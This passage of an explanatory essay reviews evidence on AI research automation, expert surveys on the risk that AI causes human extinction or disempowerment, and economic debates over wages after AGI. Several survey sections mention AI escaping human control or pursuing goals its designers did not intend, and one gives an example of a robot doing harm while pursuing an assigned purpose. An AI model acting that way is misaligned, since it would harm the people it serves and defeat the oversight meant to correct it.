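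Computing power may be the most serious obstacle. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how far extra thinking can replace experiments. If every promising idea eventually needs a large test on scarce chips, most of a million new researchers would be waiting for chips. Much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data are evidence against an explosion through software alone. If researchers can learn enough from small tests, as they already do to some extent, such an explosion remains possible.

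*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the evidence on this question as inconclusive. It cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its R&D computing power for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. OpenAI evidently considers the experiments essential.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and adopting those products. Even if invention became very fast, organisations would still have to test the products, change their rules and retrain their staff. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

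The record so far supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Slow adoption would therefore delay an explosion less than it would delay the effects on most people's lives.

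### AI research by AI in 2026

In August 2026, the Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in the industry believed the world had reached the singularity. It defined this as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. They may be right by that definition, but it is easy to meet. Better chips have long helped engineers design the next generation of chips, and progress did not run away. For that to happen, the feedback must also be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or more chips.

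Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing their own code, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to giving whole files to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. AI wrote only a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025, but over 80 per cent in May 2026. By the spring of 2026, engineers were adding about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Neither figure is good evidence of research progress, since a program can be long without containing a new idea.

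Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company can check the result.

OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues. The trade publication Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers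 find the systems useful, or at least that the company is willing to pay for them, but it doesn't measure what the research produces. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about four and a half points. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, which makes r about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of four and a half points must therefore double research effort, so each point has to add about 15 per cent.

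They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Technical workers who answered a METR survey also reported a smaller gain, saying that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

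On this evidence, a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by the middle of 2026. It may be getting closer, though, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

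Crossing this threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose building a model takes two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to zero, the total falls only by half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step too. For similar reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than across the whole economy. AI might surpass human programmers and mathematicians years before it speeds up drug trials or does plumbing better than people.

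### How quickly researchers expect superintelligence to follow

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that human-level machines existed and estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Respondents from among the hundred most cited authors in AI gave lower medians of 5 and 50 per cent. When AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, the median researcher gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI.

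Most of these researchers therefore expected superintelligence to follow, but over decades. They answered before AI wrote much of the code at AI companies, so their views may have changed. Newer forecasts are still cautious. In 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. His forecast seems much bolder, but it was about full automation of AI research, and if r is below 1, that would speed up progress greatly before it slowed down again.

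### Time to adapt

The speed of the change affects people's prospects even if the technology at the end is the same. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that contributes to the problem he describes.

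Some defences are also harder to speed up than the threats they counter. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person. In computer security, though, attack and defence might accelerate together, and AI could also help governments respond faster. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general, which would give societies more warning.

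Fast progress would also bring benefits sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, describes decades of scientific and technical progress compressed into years or months, with longer healthy lives and enough wealth for everyone to live like a billionaire. A delay would make patients wait longer for cures, but it would also give people time to find out what a new system does before they depend on it, and to change course if they don't like the result.

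In September 2026 Amodei argued for gaining some of that time. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators can warn that a system is dangerous, but a company that slows down alone may let a competitor take the lead.

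## What have experts answered when asked what becomes of humans?

Emerj interviewed 32 AI researchers with PhDs for *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* and asked whether humans would still have a role once machines far exceeded them in intelligence. Thousands of researchers have answered larger surveys, but most of those surveys cover how likely a very good or very bad outcome is, not what place people would have in it.

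### The Emerj interviews

According to Emerj, which publishes articles on AI for business readers, 63 per cent of the researchers expected humans to keep a role, and 33 per cent thought humans might or might not keep one. Only one was sure that humans would become irrelevant. The article is undated, but Emerj probably published it between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because it mentions "the late Stephen Hawking", who died in March 2018, and the earliest period in its breakdown of predicted dates begins in 2021.

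Emerj can't have counted all 32 interviews, because a third of 32 is not a whole number. The published percentages all fit 27 answers: 17 researchers who expected humans to have a role, nine who thought it could go either way and one who expected humans to become irrelevant. Even if these 27 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share expecting a role could easily be between 44 and 78 per cent.

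The experts Emerj interviewed are unlikely to be a random sample. Several were already known for writing about superhuman machines, and researchers who find the idea silly have little reason to give an interview about it. Emerj also had an interest in the subject. Other articles in the same series discuss how the United Nations, businesses and governments should guide "post-human" intelligence, a question that matters only if such intelligence is coming.

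Six of the researchers, or 22 per cent, expected people to act as managers. Four thought people would choose what the machines worked towards, and two thought AI would remain a tool like any other. One researcher, Alex Lu, argued that machines have no purpose of their own, so humans would still drive the world. But a machine can do harm while pursuing a purpose that people gave it, as in Emerj's example of a cleaning robot that throws away the cat.

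Another eight, or 30 per cent, expected people to find a niche among other kinds of minds. This could mean sharing power with machines or leaving most decisions to them. Pieter Mosterman compared it to the time when Neanderthals lived alongside *Homo sapiens*. The Neanderthals died out, so the comparison is less comforting than he seems to have intended.

Emerj put the economist Robin Hanson's answer in its own category. He thought biological people could live as rich capitalists, directing from a distance how their wealth is spent. Brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains that think as those people did, would do most of the work. The first emulations would come from scans that destroy the original brain. Hanson's capitalists resemble the citizens of the shareholders' country described earlier, who live well but aren't needed for anything.

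The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach thought human minds were unlikely to play an important role, unless the AI kept them in a zoo on a whim. He thought people could compete with such machines only by changing so much that nothing recognisably human remained. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, agreed that people could not compete with superintelligence. He concluded that people have their best chance to shape the future now, by designing superintelligence to be safe and beneficial.

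Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, said that humanity has a foundational role in choosing these systems' goals and writing their rules. He thought the whole network would serve human needs if people designed it properly. Emerj quotes him among the researchers who expected a niche for people, and Yampolskiy among those who thought the outcome was up to us. Yet both said that a good outcome depends on proper design, much as Good did in 1965. The 63 per cent and the 33 per cent therefore differ partly in emphasis.

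Humans could keep a role and still fare badly. In its discussion of futures where humans still matter, Emerj quotes Andras Kornai's prediction that the rich will live comfortably and the poor will be ignored. Five of the researchers said that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and one of them, Kevin LaGrandeur, gave even odds that people would be on the verge of extinction. Everyone who expected humans to have no role, or thought either outcome was possible, wanted international organisations to respond in some way.

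### Good and bad outcomes

AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Its example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, and its example of an extremely bad one is human extinction.

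Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 and found that 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least that chance. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents thought both extremes possible. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that most AI researchers expect a good future or that most see a real danger of catastrophe.

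Researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and was still 10 per cent in 2023. They seem to have become less hopeful without becoming much more afraid.

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecasts for HLMI earlier, but the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The share who gave it at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

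Answers to other surveys vary widely. People surveyed by Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Grace and colleagues list several later surveys. In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of a 2 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors said they were optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17 per cent said they were pessimistic.

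These results are compatible, because a professor can be optimistic, find a catastrophe plausible and put its probability at 2 per cent. Respondents can call an outcome plausible even if they think it unlikely, and can call themselves optimistic if they are more hopeful than fearful, so neither answer shows how much risk they see.

### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts also asks more directly about the worst outcomes, giving each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. In the general version, respondents estimate how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version limits the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The third keeps the general wording but covers only the next 100 years.

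In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general and 100-year versions and 10 per cent for the control version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for the general version, which is over three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

The medians are not quite consistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet 51 per cent of those who received the control version put the probability at 10 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent of those who received the general version. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it may also arise because people often judge a disaster more likely when given a cause they can picture.

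Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median for the general version was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The median had doubled in fourteen months, but the mean had risen by only two percentage points, and opinion had changed much less than the doubling suggests. Respondents favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, and 47 per cent had already answered 10 or more in 2023, so only a few more had to do so for the median to jump from 5 to 10.

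Across all three versions, the share of respondents who answered at least 10 per cent rose from about 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024. About a quarter in 2024 gave at least a 25 per cent chance. Many AI researchers therefore believe that AI carries a serious risk of ending human influence, and many already did before the median reached 10 per cent.

The researchers were divided on whether AI should slow down. AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent. 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Someone can fear a catastrophe and still prefer fast progress without contradiction, for instance because AI might cure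 diseases.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, several researchers told reporters that the survey was biased towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions reflected the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built.

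His objection applies to the question with five outcomes, where a researcher who thinks HLMI impossible still has to describe its effects. It doesn't apply to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which aren't conditional on HLMI existing. The two types of question produced similar medians in 2023, so assuming HLMI would exist probably made little difference.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracts people from urgent problems AI already causes. A more precise question would make it clearer what respondents had in mind, but it might not produce lower estimates, since the version that named loss of control as the cause had the highest median.

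Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees and calls the answers rough guesses. She argues that they still matter because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the survey disproves that. That is a good reason to conduct the survey, but not to treat the 10 per cent figure as a measurement.

Some critics suspect that respondents write 5 per cent when they mean a much smaller probability. In one experiment, college graduates lowered their estimates almost a millionfold after reading examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million and rounds to a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small risks, gave slightly higher answers than the rest.

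Other critics questioned who had answered. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. If people in that movement were more likely than others to reply, they could have raised the median. Grace tested this by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent.

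That is strong evidence against the suspicion, because people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey to publicise it. Few respondents can have quit at the questions about extinction, since 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. About 15 per cent of the people who opened it left without answering anything, but most of them had probably not seen the word "extinction", which first appeared on the third page.

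Researchers may also decline because they dislike this kind of survey, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts asked those who had declined why they did. Only twelve answered, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Nobody knows how common that attitude is among the thousands who gave no reason.

The known differences between groups affect the result in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate reduces the overall estimate. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that such surveys include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

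Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suggested that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they receive less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates, so extra junior respondents would not have changed the result much. The survey still leaves out the ethicists, and Grace and colleagues have no similar evidence about how including them would affect the estimates.

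A self-selected group can give very different answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI asked the audience a question adapted from the general version. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked over two years later, but much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk.

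### Which catastrophe do they mean?

Grace considers one weakness of her survey more serious than most of the critics' complaints. She worded the questions to cover both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but no longer matter, so nobody can tell how much of the 10 per cent refers to each. She suspects that extinction accounts for a small part, because some respondents described other disasters in their comments.

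The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by counting only deaths. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive, or over 800 million, died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

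The panelists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. Their estimate with rapid progress was 15 per cent by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

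The institute's figures do not include an overall estimate of the risk. Someone with the median expert's views would presumably put it between 2 and 10 per cent, depending on how likely they thought rapid progress was.

The 59 safety leaders who gave their dates for AGI in February 2026 were more pessimistic. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover other dangers, such as nuclear war. The choice of participants probably raised these figures, just as it probably made their AGI dates earlier.

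The participants' comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived in it, so deliberately handing the world to machines that shared those values would not count. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

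The table shows how four surveys would probably classify the shareholders' country and the island of ten thousand survivors from the first section, if AI caused them. The "Delphi study" in the last row is a survey of 272 experts on AI risks, carried out in late 2025.

| Survey | What counts | The shareholders' country | The island | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | Probably counts | Counts | 10% |
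| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Depends on the respondent | Counts | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Doesn't count | Counts if the deaths came quickly | 2% (slow progress); 10% (rapid) |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, by 2030 | Doesn't count | Counts if it happened by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

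The 10 per cent figures from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore measure different things. The AI Impacts figure includes futures where nobody dies, while the institute's figure includes disasters from which humanity would recover, since a catastrophe that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion alive. The institute would not count it as a catastrophe if birth rates fell until only the islanders remained.

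*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* includes a note collecting individuals' estimates of the chance of human extinction specifically. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulated AI nor coordinated a slowdown. These estimates became public during the alarm of autumn 2026, when researchers with more ordinary opinions had less reason to announce theirs.

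### Smaller catastrophes

The Delphi researchers collected anonymous answers in three rounds, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers after each round and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most famous participant. The 272 specialists came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

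The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts as catastrophic, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so most of these catastrophes would still leave room for humans.

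The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more sceptical of disasters on this scale. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Together these answers imply about a 15 per cent chance by 2031. By comparison, if the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 per cent.

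The risks overlap, so the figure implied by the Delphi answers is lower, but the two groups still seem far apart. This may be partly because the institute asked about an event, whereas some of the Delphi risks, such as unemployment and false information, could cost $100 billion through years of small losses. The Delphi experts' answers also depended heavily on what people do. If companies and governments took practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. One of the five was the centralisation of power, and another was inequality combined with unemployment. These threaten people's control and livelihoods more than their survival.

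The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about political control. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of those eight would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same. Such a shift would involve a few people taking power from everyone else, which could happen without machines ruling anyone.

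### What researchers worry about most

When researchers choose their own words, few mention extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. More named control or alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because someone who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10 per cent chance may still worry more about something nearly certain. Grace notes that only 4 per cent of those invited to the London survey replied.

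The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), says that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. More than four in ten saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's French report, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* That is roughly in line with AI Impacts' findings, although 103 people are too few to show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

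The Cybernews respondents also chose the greatest danger of the next ten years, and 37.9 per cent picked misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2 per cent chose structural effects, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power in a few companies. Only 20.4 per cent chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, even though the poll took place a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

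For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 and found similar worries. Twenty of the researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that companies would speed up progress in secret.

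AI Impacts comes closest to asking separately about control, livelihood and purpose. It presents eleven scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69 and 72 per cent said the same of engineered viruses and similar weapons, authoritarian control and growing inequality, and 46 per cent said it of powerful AI with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether a respondent is concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

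Of the eleven possibilities, respondents in 2023 were least concerned that people would struggle to find meaning in their lives once machines did nearly all the work, but more than 30 per cent still thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern. Forty-seven per cent thought the same of the possibility that this automation would leave most people economically powerless.

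## Would people still be able to earn a living?

Some AI researchers worry that automation could leave most people economically powerless, but economists have studied the possibility more closely. They start from the past two centuries, in which machines took over one kind of work after another, yet average wages rose and high unemployment never became permanent. But *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, argues that this pattern isn't guaranteed to continue. Technology created jobs while production still needed people, and it may stop creating them once production no longer needs people.

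### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 10 contracts or examine 20 patients, while a person can draft one contract or examine four patients. Each patient examined means half a contract fewer from the machine but only a quarter of a contract fewer from the person, so the person has a comparative advantage in examining patients.

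Now suppose one machine and ten people have 40 patients to examine within the hour. If the people examine all the patients, the machine can draft ten contracts. If the machine examines 20 of them, five people must examine the rest, and the other five can draft only five contracts. The first arrangement is better for everyone. The machine would have to draft two fewer contracts to replace one person, so its owner gains by paying anything less than the value of two contracts for an hour of human work. The person could have drafted only one contract in that hour, so they gain from any wage above the value of one.

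The example works because there is only one machine. If anyone can build and run another for $2.50 an hour, replacing an hour of the person's work takes 12 minutes of machine time and costs 50 cents. The wage for that hour can't stay above 50 cents, because employers would add machines instead. People still have a comparative advantage in examining patients, and they still gain from trade. But as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the principle implies nothing about the level of wages or the number of jobs.

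Whether anyone could live on 50 cents an hour depends on prices. A contract now costs 25 cents, so an hour's wage still buys two. If food and housing became equally cheap, a person might live well on that wage. But food and housing need land and energy. The owners of machines want these too, and each additional machine tends to make them more expensive.

The result also changes if nobody can add machines. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024) bases his optimism on the argument that computing power will always be limited, and that this limits AI but not people. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if AI uses it to work as a doctor for an hour, and $2,000 if AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. The human still keeps the job, because an AI appointment would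 mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith adds that customers in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith thinks this holds however much AI there is, because a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because if computing power earns much more than it costs to produce, investors will produce more until the difference disappears. Smith's best answer is that chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so supply might never catch up with demand. In his reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman also objects that comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough.

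Recent figures partly support both sides. *Economic impact of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years, although Epoch AI measured the fall on tests of mathematics, science and games rather than on whole jobs. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used the best models. The world has more than three billion workers, so a shortage of computing power could protect many of them for a while. But with efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents.

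When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called plentiful jobs possible, not certain. Those jobs depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that humans need. Such laws would create that limit if chip-making did not.

### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett is much more pessimistic about wages. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

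He begins with a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its old level.

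Land prevents a full recovery because investors can't produce more of it. Suppose that land accounts for a tenth of the formula, labour for six tenths and capital for three. A hundredfold increase in both labour and capital then lowers the wage by 37 per cent, and technology would have to become 58 per cent more productive to offset this. AGI might well achieve that by speeding up research, so Barnett thinks wages could stay high for many years. But he argues that productivity can't keep growing forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply it by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

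The physical limits to technology are a good reason to expect wages to fall eventually, but a timescale of 30,000 years doesn't help us judge what will happen by 2045 or 2125. Barnett's odds for those dates must therefore depend on his short-run argument that AGIs could multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But AGIs could also speed up construction, and nobody knows by how much.

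Wages below subsistence are hard to sustain in an economy that depends on human workers, because some would starve and the survivors would become scarce enough to earn more. With AGI, wages can fall to the cost of the energy that runs a machine, and the economy can keep going without human workers because machines can do the work.

Smith and Barnett agree on more than their titles suggest. Smith accepts that AI could price people out of energy and food, as Moravec's robots would in a completely free market. He compares this to farms using most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes go short, but he expects governments to prevent it. Barnett also allows for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers, and says his odds would be higher without them. They disagree mainly about what will be scarce. People would keep their wages if chips are scarce, but might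 not if land and energy are.

No economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Both sides of this debate have to explain why motor vehicles replaced horses even though horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Stables took up valuable city land and horses needed people to look after them, and their owners found better uses for the land and the labor. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but there are far fewer horses than before.

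The comparison with horses holds for wages, because a worker's upkeep can cost more than the work is worth. In other respects people are much better placed than horses were, because they can own property, vote and buy things, and no owner decides how many children they have. But none of these advantages makes human labour more valuable, so someone with no property or political influence would be in much the same position as a horse.

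### Two models of wages after AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an economic model of the whole transition. It divides all work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of the computing power required, starting with those that need the least. Every task contributes to the final product, and more of one can't fully make up for less of another, so people earn a premium as long as production requires tasks that machines can't do.

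Automation pushes wages down by moving displaced workers into the remaining human tasks, while investment in more machines pushes wages up by making those tasks more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's plainer account of the model, explains that wages can fall even if machines never take over every task, provided automation is fast enough. The four scenarios differ in which tasks machines can do and when.

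| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise for ever, almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

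In the baseline scenario, wages collapse and then stand still while output grows by 18 per cent a year. The values that Korinek and Suh chose imply that the wage ends up 64 per cent below its starting level. They also imply that, with the machines available at the start, the collapse would be complete once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. Nearly a fifth of tasks would still need people, but too many people would be competing to do them.

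Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. When they add a resource such as minerals, whose supply nobody can increase, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. In their simulation, wages peak after about ten years. When AI also automates research, productivity grows so quickly that wages rise sharply again. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but did not model them together, so their work doesn't show whether wages would end up high or low.

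Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, sounds more hopeful in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. Only bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. He assumes that AI can do everything with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because computing power has more valuable uses.

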